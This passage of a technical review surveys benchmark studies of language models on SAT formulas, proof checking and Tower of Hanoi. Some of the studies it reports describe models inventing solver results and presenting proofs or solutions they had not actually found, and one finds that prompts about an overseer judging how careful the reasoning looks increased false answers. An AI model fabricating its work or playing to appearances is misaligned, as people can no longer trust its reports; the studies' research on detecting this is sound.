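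Missing answers distort some of these scores. Mistral Large 3 scored only 38% on satisfiable random formulas, but it gave no readable verdict on 58% of them. About nine in ten of the verdicts it did give were correct. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, gave no verdict on 78% of all the formulas, so Verma left it out of the main results. In a later test, a reasoning model used up its limit of 16,384 tokens on the dense random formulas, the unsatisfiable family that was easiest for Glucose.

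### Two literals per clause

Solving a 3-SAT problem requires reading a formula, keeping track of values and making choices that may have to be reversed much later. These late reversals are unnecessary in 2-SAT, where every clause has two literals.

Suppose the search guesses that a literal ℓ is true in a 2-SAT formula. Every clause that contains ¬ℓ now has one literal left, so propagation makes that literal true, which may create more unit clauses. If propagation stops without a conflict, every clause that contains an assigned variable is true, because whenever one of its literals became false, propagation made the other true. The remaining clauses contain only unset variables, so the guess can't cause a conflict later and the search never has to return to it.

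If propagation reaches a conflict, ℓ must be false, and the search propagates ¬ℓ instead. If that also reaches a conflict, the formula is unsatisfiable. The search never has to reverse more than one guess at a time, and with n variables it needs at most 2n rounds of propagation. In 3-SAT, however, a false literal may leave a clause with two unassigned literals, and that shorter clause can conflict with a guess made much later.

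Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. GPT-5 kept a high paired score throughout. DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small formulas but became unstable at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, failed almost completely beyond 10. GPT-5 did well here but had timeouts on 3-SAT, which suggests that long searches caused much of its difficulty there. However, 2-SAT formulas are also shorter, since random ones become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, so GPT-5 also had less to read.

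R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT and on Horn formulas, which propagation alone can decide. The other models that Hazra and colleagues tested did worse on 2-SAT near the threshold of one clause per variable, although 2-SAT doesn't require deep search either.

### Long cycles

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built 2-SAT formulas with known structures to find out which structures cause errors. They tested seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, most of them reasoning models. Each formula appeared in six wordings, for example as rules about party guests, team members or open doors. The scores for each structure and size cover ten formulas, or 60 prompts.

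One structure is the implication cycle. A clause such as (¬a ∨ b) means that if a is true, b must be true. In an implication cycle, these steps lead from a literal to its negation and back again:

```
(¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂)  (v₂ ∨ v₃)  (¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₁)     v₁ → ¬v₂ → v₃ → ¬v₁
(v₁ ∨ v₄)  (¬v₄ ∨ ¬v₅)  (v₅ ∨ v₁)       ¬v₁ → v₄ → ¬v₅ → v₁
```

Setting v₁ to either value forces the opposite value. DPLL refutes such a formula after two conflicts, whichever variable of the cycle it guesses first. A longer cycle needs more propagation but no more guesses.

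The models did well on short cycles and much worse on long ones. Qwen3-Next-80B, from September 2025, fell from 100% correct at 5 clauses to 77% at 100 clauses, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 92% to 40%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, from spring 2025, fell from 83% to 0%.

A separate table of wrong "satisfiable" verdicts makes it possible to split these failures by cause. The figures below are percentages averaged over all seven sizes, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the first two from 100:

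| Model | Right | Wrongly "satisfiable" | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 89.1 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 77.9 | 21.7 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.6 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 39.3 | 33.3 | 27.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.4 | 88.3 | 0.3 |

All of gpt-oss-120b's errors were therefore wrong verdicts. It never ran out of tokens, and it missed the contradiction in about a quarter of the formulas. Nearly half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers contained no usable verdict, mostly because they exceeded the 16,384-token limit. Its low score thus partly reflects this limit, which was half that of the models outside the Phi family. Llama 3.3, the only model in the table without reasoning training, called almost every formula satisfiable.

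### Correct verdicts without a solution

The preference for "satisfiable" makes a model look better than it is on satisfiable formulas. Es-sebbani and colleagues therefore also asked for an assignment and checked it against every clause. They call a correct assignment a valid witness.

The gap between verdicts and witnesses was widest for equivalence cores. In these formulas, a few variables are free, and each of the others must equal one of the free variables or its negation. Two clauses enforce each constraint. For example, (¬y ∨ p) and (y ∨ ¬p) make y equal to p. Solving them takes no backtracking, because any values for the free variables work and unit propagation sets the rest.

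Each entry gives the percentage of correct verdicts, followed by the percentage of valid witnesses:

| Equivalence core | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next-80B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clauses | 100 / 1.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 100 / 83.3 |
| 20 clauses | 96.7 / 0 | 100 / 63.3 | 100 / 50.0 |
| 50 clauses | 93.3 / 0 | 98.3 / 8.3 | 100 / 8.3 |

gpt-oss-120b gave the correct verdict on every prompt at every size, yet at 50 clauses it produced a valid assignment for only one prompt in twelve. Witness validity is a strict measure, since one wrong value makes the whole assignment invalid. A formula with 50 clauses has 25 variables that depend on the free ones. If a model set each of these correctly 90.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 25 would be right about 8% of the time. The low score is therefore compatible with a model that understands the rules but makes occasional mistakes.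 However, it means that the perfect verdict score can't be used as evidence that the model had found solutions.

The models produced more valid witnesses on formulas where a simple default satisfies many of the clauses. In one family, some pairs of clauses fix the values of certain variables, and the remaining clauses contain only positive or only negative literals, so setting all the other variables to true, or all to false, satisfies them. At 100 clauses, gpt-oss-120b still gave a valid witness in 83% of cases.

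Shuffling the clauses, which leaves the logic unchanged, changed performance on every family and improved it on equivalence cores. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighbouring clauses in the original order had led the models to commit to a wrong structure too early. Adding clauses about unrelated variables made satisfiable formulas harder for the models, although a solver would handle those clauses separately. When half of a formula was a renamed copy of the other half, the models rarely detected this.

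The six fixed wordings gave similar results, whether they described guests or doors. Scores were about 25 points lower on problems of similar size when a language model had written the clauses into short stories. An automatic check confirmed that 95.4% of the story clauses expressed the intended literals on the first attempt, and the rest were rewritten or replaced with a fixed sentence. The clauses were the same, so most of the loss must come from the models' difficulty extracting them from the stories.

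### Reading "or" as "and"

A model can also misread a clause written as a list of numbers, as in DIMACS notation. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on random formulas with 3 to 16 variables and four clauses per variable, presented in mathematical notation, in DIMACS notation and as two kinds of story about cookies. Every model did best with mathematical notation. When asked to find a satisfying assignment for the same formulas, R1 scored 9 points lower and QwQ-32B 10 points lower with DIMACS than with mathematical notation.

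DIMACS notation contains no "or" signs, and transcripts from the two models show how this can lead to errors. Both began by stating correctly that a clause needs at least one true literal. They then broke that rule while working on individual clauses:

| Model | Clause | State at that point | What the model concluded | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | `-2 -9 6 0` | x₆ false | x₂ and x₉ must both be false | at least one of them must be false |
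| R1 | `-5 -1 0` | no values needed | x₅ and x₁ must both be false | at least one of them must be false |
| QwQ-32B | `-1 -2 -4 0` | x₁ and x₂ false | x₄ must be false | nothing, because the clause is already true |

On another formula, QwQ-32B also began by reading the clause `5 3 -4 9 0` as a list of four values, but it corrected the mistake at the next clause.

Reading "or" as "and" sets values that nothing forces, as R1's mistakes did in the trace above. R1 and QwQ-32B worked directly on the DIMACS lines. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which sometimes translated the lines into mathematical notation first, were less accurate overall, but their accuracy varied less between formats.

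Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the errors that o3-mini, R1 and QwQ-32B made on 20 pairs of formulas, and checked a tenth of the labels by hand. When the task was to find an assignment, Claude labeled 10% of o3-mini's answers, 65% of R1's and 60% of QwQ-32B's as containing "fabricated execution", which covers invented solver results and claims that a clause is true when it is not. It found ordinary errors in step-by-step reasoning in 5%, 20% and 35% of the answers, respectively. An answer could receive both labels.

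The boundary between the two categories is uncertain. A model may mark a clause as true because of an error in tracking x₃, without fabricating anything, so the label depends on how the judge interprets the text. Zhao and colleagues found that fabrication became more common on problems where a solver needed more guesses, rising from 10% to 69% of o3-mini's answers. But this comparison includes harder tasks, such as finding a minimal set of contradictory clauses, so part of the increase may come from the type of task.

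Training improved one model's search for satisfying assignments but not its ability to extract formulas from stories. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on formulas of 3 to 8 variables in mathematical notation, rewarding each correct assignment. On the test formulas, which had up to 16 variables, its success rate rose from 13% to 71%. When the same formulas were written as stories about cookies, its success rate fell from 4% to less than 1%.

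## Formulas with no solution: showing that nothing was missed

An "unsatisfiable" verdict comes with no assignment to check, so it is only as reliable as the search behind it. Suppose a search on the running formula tries x₁ true, finds the conflict in C4 and stops with "unsatisfiable". That answer is wrong for the original formula, whose solution has x₁ false, but right for the changed formula, which has none. Scoring formulas in pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did, exposes such an incomplete search, but scoring verdicts on unsatisfiable formulas alone does not.

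### The refutation of the running formula

In the changed formula, where C8 is (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄), the two conflicts give a refutation of seven resolution steps. Resolving C4 with C3, C2 and C1 in turn gives (¬x₁), resolving C8 with C3, C6 and C5 in turn gives (x₁), and resolving these two results gives the empty clause. A reader can check each step from the two clauses it combines, without knowing how the search went. The proof does not use C7, the only clause that contains x₅.

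With the original C8, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₄), the steps to (¬x₁) are still correct, but the steps to (x₁) cannot begin. The proof fails in the branch that contains the solution, because C8 and C3 both contain x₄ and resolving them cannot remove it.

### Proofs that a program can check

Resolution proofs of industrial formulas can become too large to store, so solvers write down much less. They record only the clauses they learn, in order, ending with the empty clause. For the changed formula, the file has two lines:

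```
-1 0
0
```

The first line is the learned clause (¬x₁), and the second is the empty clause. To check a clause, a program assumes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation. If this ends in a conflict, the clause follows from the ones before it. Assuming x₁ true forces x₂, x₃ and x₄ and makes C4 false, so the first line passes. For the second line there is nothing to assume, but (¬x₁) is now a unit clause, which forces x₃, x₂ and x₄ and makes C8 false.

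Testing whether an arbitrary clause follows from a formula is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable. As *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024) explains, proofs therefore contain only steps a simple rule can confirm. The clauses a clause-learning solver derives from its conflicts always pass the propagation test, so the solver mostly has to log them.

If the file contained only the second line, the checker would reject it, because unit propagation alone finds no contradiction in the changed formula. A model that writes that it tried every case and found no solution has produced the equivalent of this one-line file. To make its answer checkable, it would have to list the clause that closed each branch.

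The usual proof format is DRAT, short for "deletion resolution asymmetric tautology". According to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021), the SAT Competition had accepted no other format for seven years. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines two kinds of step. One of them, deletion, removes a clause that the proof no longer needs, which makes checking faster. The checker does not have to verify deletions, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

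An added clause must pass either the propagation test or a weaker one, which allows clauses that remove some solutions but never all of them. Suppose the new clause starts with the literal ℓ. For each existing clause that contains ¬ℓ, the checker combines the new clause with the rest of the existing one, and the result must pass the propagation test. Solvers need the weaker test to add clauses such as (x₅), where x₅ is a pure literal. This clause does not follow from the running formula, but no clause contains ¬x₅, so there is nothing to test and the line `5 0` is valid.

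The weaker test also makes some proofs much shorter. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) notes that DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution, which lets a proof introduce new variables. Extended resolution has short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas and ordinary resolution does not, but a solver that only learns clauses won't find these refutations.

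The checker may contain mistakes too. One remedy is LRAT, a proof format that lists the clauses to use at each step, called hints, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. For the changed formula, the hints are C1, C2, C3 and C4 for the first line, and (¬x₁), C5, C6, C3 and C8 for the second. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes a fast, unverified program that adds the hints and a simpler program, itself proved correct, that checks the result. An error in the fast program therefore can't make the checker accept a wrong proof.

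In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write proof checkers together with proofs of their correctness. The work uncovered faults in three existing proof checkers, including DRAT-trim, and in several solvers, including the widely used z3, which had wrongly reported formulas unsatisfiable. The verification of the agents' own checker had a gap at first. Someone could swap the commands that print its two verdicts, making it accept every bad proof, and the program would still pass verification. Philipp closed the gap by extending the verification to the printed verdict.

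### Searching for a solution that does not exist

*The Tell-Tale Trace*, from August 2026, examined what models write when they get these formulas wrong. It tested Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion, and OLMo2 with 13 billion. It presented each formula with three different prompts: a plain one, one that mentioned an overseer checking whether the reasoning looked careful, and one that stressed appearing methodical. To compare successes with failures, it focused on difficulty levels where a model was right 30% to 90% of the time.

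At these levels, Llama3-70B was right on 53% of satisfiable formulas but only 16% of unsatisfiable ones, for which it usually gave a solution that did not exist. The real gap is larger, because answers on satisfiable formulas had to include a valid assignment, while answers on unsatisfiable ones needed only the right verdict. Both prompts about appearances raised the rate of false solutions. The Qwen models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas, so not all language models have this weakness. The problems came from *SATBench* (2025), in which OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 65.0% on hard unsatisfiable puzzles, against 50% for guessing.

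A program labelled each sentence of the chains of thought by its function, such as checking a clause or looking for a contradiction. Chains that wrongly ended in "satisfiable" contained fewer sentences about contradictions and more that tested a candidate assignment, often repeatedly. This suggests that the models were searching for a solution instead of trying to show that none existed.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. After the study removed the features that give away the answer, the labels still distinguished Llama3-70B's false solutions from its correct refutations with a score of 0.795, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.570 when the study used only the text before the model committed to an answer, so much of the difference may lie in how the chains end.

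Early stopping is harder to establish. On 105 satisfiable problems that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right, Llama3-8B's chains averaged 3,294 characters and Qwen3-14B's averaged 7,936, although both mentioned a similar share of the clauses. But compared with correct chains from Llama3-70B, the wrong chains were longer, at 3,555 characters against 2,284. Chain length reflects the model's family at least as much as whether it stopped too soon.

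A second experiment reran Llama3-70B on unsatisfiable formulas with a new prompt that described DPLL without naming it. The prompt told the model to pick a variable, try both values, propagate the consequences and look for an impossible clause. It also told the model to answer "satisfiable" only with a fully checked assignment.

| Prompt | Right | False solutions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | |
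| "Try again carefully" | 10.0% | 6 of 52 |
| Search for a contradiction | 85.0% | 44 of 52 |

The percentages fit a set of 60 formulas, of which the model first got eight right. If so, the plain retry corrected six wrong answers but got all eight of the originally correct ones wrong.

The large improvement from the third prompt has two possible explanations. Llama3-70B may be able to do the search when told how, or the prompt may have changed its default answer. The prompt mentioned that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in the test was, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The share of sentences devoted to finding contradictions rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, but nobody checked whether the arguments were valid. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would help distinguish the two explanations.

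### Proofs with one rule

A test that checks every step avoids this problem. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models, released between late 2024 and early 2026, to write proofs in a language with a single rule of inference. A step states a formula and names up to five earlier formulas from which it follows, and a SAT solver checks that it does. The only other device is a temporary assumption, for arguments by cases or by contradiction. The changed running formula needs two steps:

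```
a := (~x1) from C1, C2, C3, C4;
false from a, C3, C5, C6, C8;
```

Without the limit of five premises per step, a model could name every premise in one step and leave all the work to the SAT solver. OpenAI's models tried this before Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the limit.

The test has 300 propositional problems, most with no more than 100 clauses, and each has a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps. Answers get a strict score and a lenient one, which comes from a checker that first repairs small errors of notation.

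| Model | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 49% |
| Grok-4 | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 41% |
| o3 | 22% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy varies widely between kinds of problem, which the averages don't show. The easiest are chains of implications that need only unit propagation. Most of the strongest models solved all of these, but o3 solved 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 55%. The hardest involve a network that links two groups of points. Each point on the left must have at least half of its links selected and each point on the right at most half, but the totals make this impossible. Every model solved fewer than 40% of these problems. Problem size does not explain the difference, since some of the easier families contain larger problems.

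Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes worked out the original problem from the formula alone. In one case it recognised a graph three-colouring problem, found four nodes that were all linked to each other, and derived the contradiction from them. Those four nodes give the formula with four pigeons and three holes, where nodes are pigeons and colours are holes.

### Contradictions spread over the whole formula

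Tseitin formulas, named after the logician Grigori Tseitin, account for 60 of the 300 problems and are among the hardest. Verma's formulas about odd and even numbers of edges are of this type. The smallest interesting case is a triangle with edges x, y and z. One corner requires an odd number of its two edges to be true, and the other two corners require an even number:

```
odd:   (x ∨ z)   (¬x ∨ ¬z)     x and z differ
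even:  (¬x ∨ y)  (x ∨ ¬y)      x and y are equal
even:  (¬y ∨ z)  (y ∨ ¬z)      y and z are equal
```

The formula is unsatisfiable, but deleting any one of the six clauses makes it satisfiable. In a larger graph, a contradiction of this kind can depend on every node, so no small group of clauses reveals it. Checking many clauses and finding them compatible therefore gives a language model very little evidence that the whole formula is satisfiable.

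A person can refute Verma's formulas with a parity argument, which shows that the odd and even requirements cannot all be met. On many graphs, resolution has no short version of this argument, but the proof language in this test does. If each node has three edges, four clauses state its requirement, and one step can combine them into a single parity formula. Further steps can merge neighbouring nodes one at a time, cancelling the edge between them. The models therefore failed even though a short proof existed. To find it, they would have had to notice the parity argument in a list of formulas that does not state it.

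### Slips, empty proofs and false countermodels

Bad notation explains only a small part of these failures. In the one-rule language, the lenient checker raised the two best models' scores by four or five percentage points, compared with an average of 19 in an easier test by Arkoudas and Batzoglou that used a more elaborate proof language. Grok-4 still failed mostly on notation after the repairs. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou read 30 of GPT-5's proofs with notation errors and found that most also contained a logical error further on.

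Some of the apparent notation errors were missing proofs. o3 sometimes returned an empty proof with a note that the problem was too complex, and the checker could not read this output. GPT-5.2 left one proof empty, claiming that the conclusion did not follow and giving an assignment as a counterexample. All 300 conclusions do follow, so GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Llama3-70B, made the same mistake as Llama3-70B did with its false solutions.

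The invalid steps were often elementary. GPT-5.2 derived A15 from (A16 ∨ A15), treating a clause with two open literals as a unit clause, much as R1 had done on random formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one invalid step from each proof that contained any, 928 steps from nine models, and asked the model that had written each step whether its conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps and gave counterexamples. They could identify the errors when asked about single steps, but did not apply the rule reliably while writing a long proof.

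That does not make every failure a slip. Dividing the estimated number of invalid steps by the number of proofs that contained any gives very different pictures:

| Model | Failed proofs (approx.) | Proofs with an invalid step | Invalid steps per such proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 141 | 58 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 234 | 79 | 4.5 |
| Grok-4 | 156 | 82 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84 | 61 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 168 | 91 | 18 |

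More than half of GPT-5.2's failures had a cause other than an invalid step, such as an empty proof or an undefined name. When its proofs did contain invalid steps, most of their steps were still valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs failed less often, but the ones with invalid steps had about 17 each. It seems to have written these proofs without having found a refutation, rather than made a slip in a real one.

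The models were also unreliable at finding errors in proofs that someone else had written. A companion test used 300 finished proofs, 53 of which Arkoudas and Batzoglou had corrupted. GPT-5.2 scored 84%, where accepting every proof would have scored 82%. It found the faulty step in only 64% of the corrupted proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% overall and did almost as well on the corrupted ones.

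## Following a given algorithm for many steps: Tower of Hanoi

A model can fail to produce a refutation because it never found an argument or because it made mistakes while writing one out. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle isolates the second cause, because a simple procedure solves it without guessing.

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to another peg. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For three disks, with pegs A, B and C, it is:

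```
move   1      2      3      4      5      6      7
disk   1      2      1      3      1      2      1
       A→C    A→B    C→B    A→C    B→A    B→C    A→C
```

The smallest disk makes every other move and always moves around the pegs in the same direction, here from A to C to B and back to A. With an even number of disks, it goes the other way. Each move in between is forced, since only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. To continue from any point, a player needs to know only the current position and whether the smallest disk moved last. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

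### Collapse at about eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let Claude and R1 write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed the listed moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary.

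Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all puzzles with five disks and almost none with eight or more. The other reasoning models' accuracy collapsed similarly, at a size that varied by model. Their chains of thought grew longer with puzzle size up to that point and then became shorter, although most were well below the token limit.

The team then put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap places by sliding and jumping.

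A constant error rate per move would produce a sudden collapse, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and also found abrupt drops. They treat abruptness as a sign that a model is matching patterns instead of following an algorithm. But they also give the formula p^(2ⁿ − 1) for the chance of solving a puzzle with n disks when each move is right with probability p. Under that formula, a model that solves 90% of eight-disk puzzles solves 66% with ten disks, 18% with twelve and 3% with thirteen, even though its accuracy per move stays the same.

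Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell faster than that. If it solved 95% of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, it made an error on about one move in 600. At that rate it would have solved 66% of the eight-disk puzzles. It solved fewer, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments had mostly measured limits on output length. A move takes about ten tokens, so listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, and the latter exceeds the limit. Lawsen conceded that most models had failed well before that point, and suggested that they had chosen to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long".

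Lawsen also found that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the original study counted these cases as failures.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. The models therefore knew the procedure, but this test does not measure whether they can carry out the steps themselves, because a computer would run the program.

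The published NeurIPS version answers these criticisms in an appendix. Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that accuracy on River Crossing mostly collapses at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves.

Their best argument against the output-length explanation is that the first wrong move came too early for a token limit to cause it. It typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. They also ran R1 with random sampling switched off, so that it always wrote the most probable token, and its accuracy collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Unlucky sampling is therefore not the main cause, although a model that never samples can still make mistakes, and longer runs give it more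 chances to make them.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble from four disks on, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. On River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work.

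### A million moves without an error

Later that year a much weaker model solved the puzzle with 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning training, and made at least three separate calls per move. Each prompt contained the rules, the procedure, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, the only parts of its output that the program passed to the next call.

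The program chose each move by voting. It kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes, with k = 3. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong answers agree. The lead of the right answer then rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. Any sequence of votes that ends at k has a mirror image that ends at −k, and the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

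```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)
```

For the full puzzle, this probability is raised to the power 1,048,575. The chance of finishing without an error is then:

| Wrong answers | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, each extra vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds in favour of the right move by 999. The margin needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of moves.

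The formula assumes that errors are independent. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. They also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. About one in ten replies above roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter replies. Discarding badly formatted replies also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

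One step still took 18 votes before the right answer won. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Several replies misread the order, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it.

Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate must have risen when it wrote the whole solution in one text. At one error per 1,000 moves, 77% of eight-disk runs would finish even without voting. Gemini 2.5 Pro also received the current position afresh but failed at about eight disks. Its prompts followed the original study, so it had to work out how to continue from the position, while GPT-4.1-mini had a rule that determined each move. No experiment has varied only that difference, so how much it contributed to the improvement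 is unknown.

### Steps that go wrong every time

Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If a single answer is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping. They gave models the solution strategy and made a separate call for each move. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any step. On Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got most steps right almost always, but a few wrong more than half the time.

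The mistakes were mostly in copying the board. After choosing a correct move, o4-mini tended to leave out one checker from a long row of identical letters, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because each disk has its own number.

When several answers for a step disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's program prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and settles the disputed step by a vote among the remaining sequences. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 16% with plain voting to 56%, using about four times as many tokens. Some steps were easier to get right when the model reached them from an earlier position. The hard steps also differed between models, so combining models might help too.

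### Other long procedures

Studies of other procedures in 2026 found the same decline with length. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on lists of simple arithmetic steps, such as "S₇ = S₆ − S₄". Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95. Among models that showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%, or about 27 of 95 steps. Models almost never corrected a wrong answer later in the same text. When steps could use results from up to seven steps back, instead of only the latest, accuracy fell by a further 24 points.

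These averages cannot be turned into one error rate per step. If the 63% accuracy at 5 steps came only from independent errors at a constant rate, accuracy at 95 steps would be about 0.02%, far below the observed 20%. The averages mix strong models with two that failed at almost every length, and many failures were missing answers or runs that stopped early.

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) asked four models to run 116 randomly generated Turing machines one move at a time, printing the whole tape after each move. From 60 moves on, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was less than 25% accurate. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. The machine's instructions appeared only at the start of the conversation, so the earlier turns must have stayed in the models' context. Restating the state after each move did not keep the models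 accurate, but the tapes were also long strings of repeated symbols, which may cause copying errors like those in Checker Jumping.

Training a model for the task can greatly improve its results. *Planning with Transformers* (2026), which uses structured context windows, reports 100% success on Tower of Hanoi at every size from 6 to 22 disks after training on as few as 30 instances.

### How many errors a DPLL run can afford

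If each token of a run is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a run of T tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^T. For DPLL, the curve that Pan and colleagues drew above the runs of their hand-built network gives T = 8p · 2^(0.08p) for p variables. They tested it only up to 20 variables, so the larger sizes below are extrapolations:

| Variables | Tokens | Errors per million tokens allowed for 90% success | Success at 100 errors per million |
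|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 485 | 217 | 95% |
| 50 | 6,400 | 16 | 53% |
| 75 | 38,400 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 100 | 204,800 | 0.5 | about 1 in 780 million |

At 50 variables, a 90% success rate requires at most about 1.6 errors per 100,000 tokens. At 100 variables, the limit is 32 times lower. This estimate is pessimistic because many errors in a DPLL run do not change the verdict, but it is also optimistic because the network writes only one token for each value it sets, while a reasoning model writes out its clause checks and uses many more.

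A search that catches its errors can tolerate many more of them. If it detects and repairs a share c of its errors, its effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − c). GPT-5.2 found the faulty step in 64% of the corrupted proofs it had to grade. With c = 0.64, a run with 100 variables could tolerate only 1.4 errors per million tokens, up from 0.5. With c = 0.99, it could tolerate 51. When models in the same study judged one step at a time, they came much closer to that level, rejecting all 928 invalid steps. However, that test contained no valid steps, so it does not show how often they would reject a correct one.

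When the search checks its work also matters. Suppose there are 100 errors per million tokens and the check never fails. If the check comes only at the end, a wrong run has to start over. With 50 variables, three attempts give an 89% chance of success, but with 100 variables it would take hundreds of millions of attempts. If the check comes after every 1,000 tokens and the search repeats only the faulty stretch, about 90% of the stretches are right the first time. The whole run with 100 variables then takes about 226,000 tokens, only a tenth more than a run without errors.

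A program can check a DPLL trace line by line, but voting suits DPLL less well. Tower of Hanoi has exactly one right move at each step, while a DPLL search can often guess any of several variables or use any of several unit clauses. Meyerson and colleagues' program counted only identical answers as agreeing, so correct votes would split between different legal moves unless the prompt fixed an order for choosing among them.

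### What reliable search in text requires

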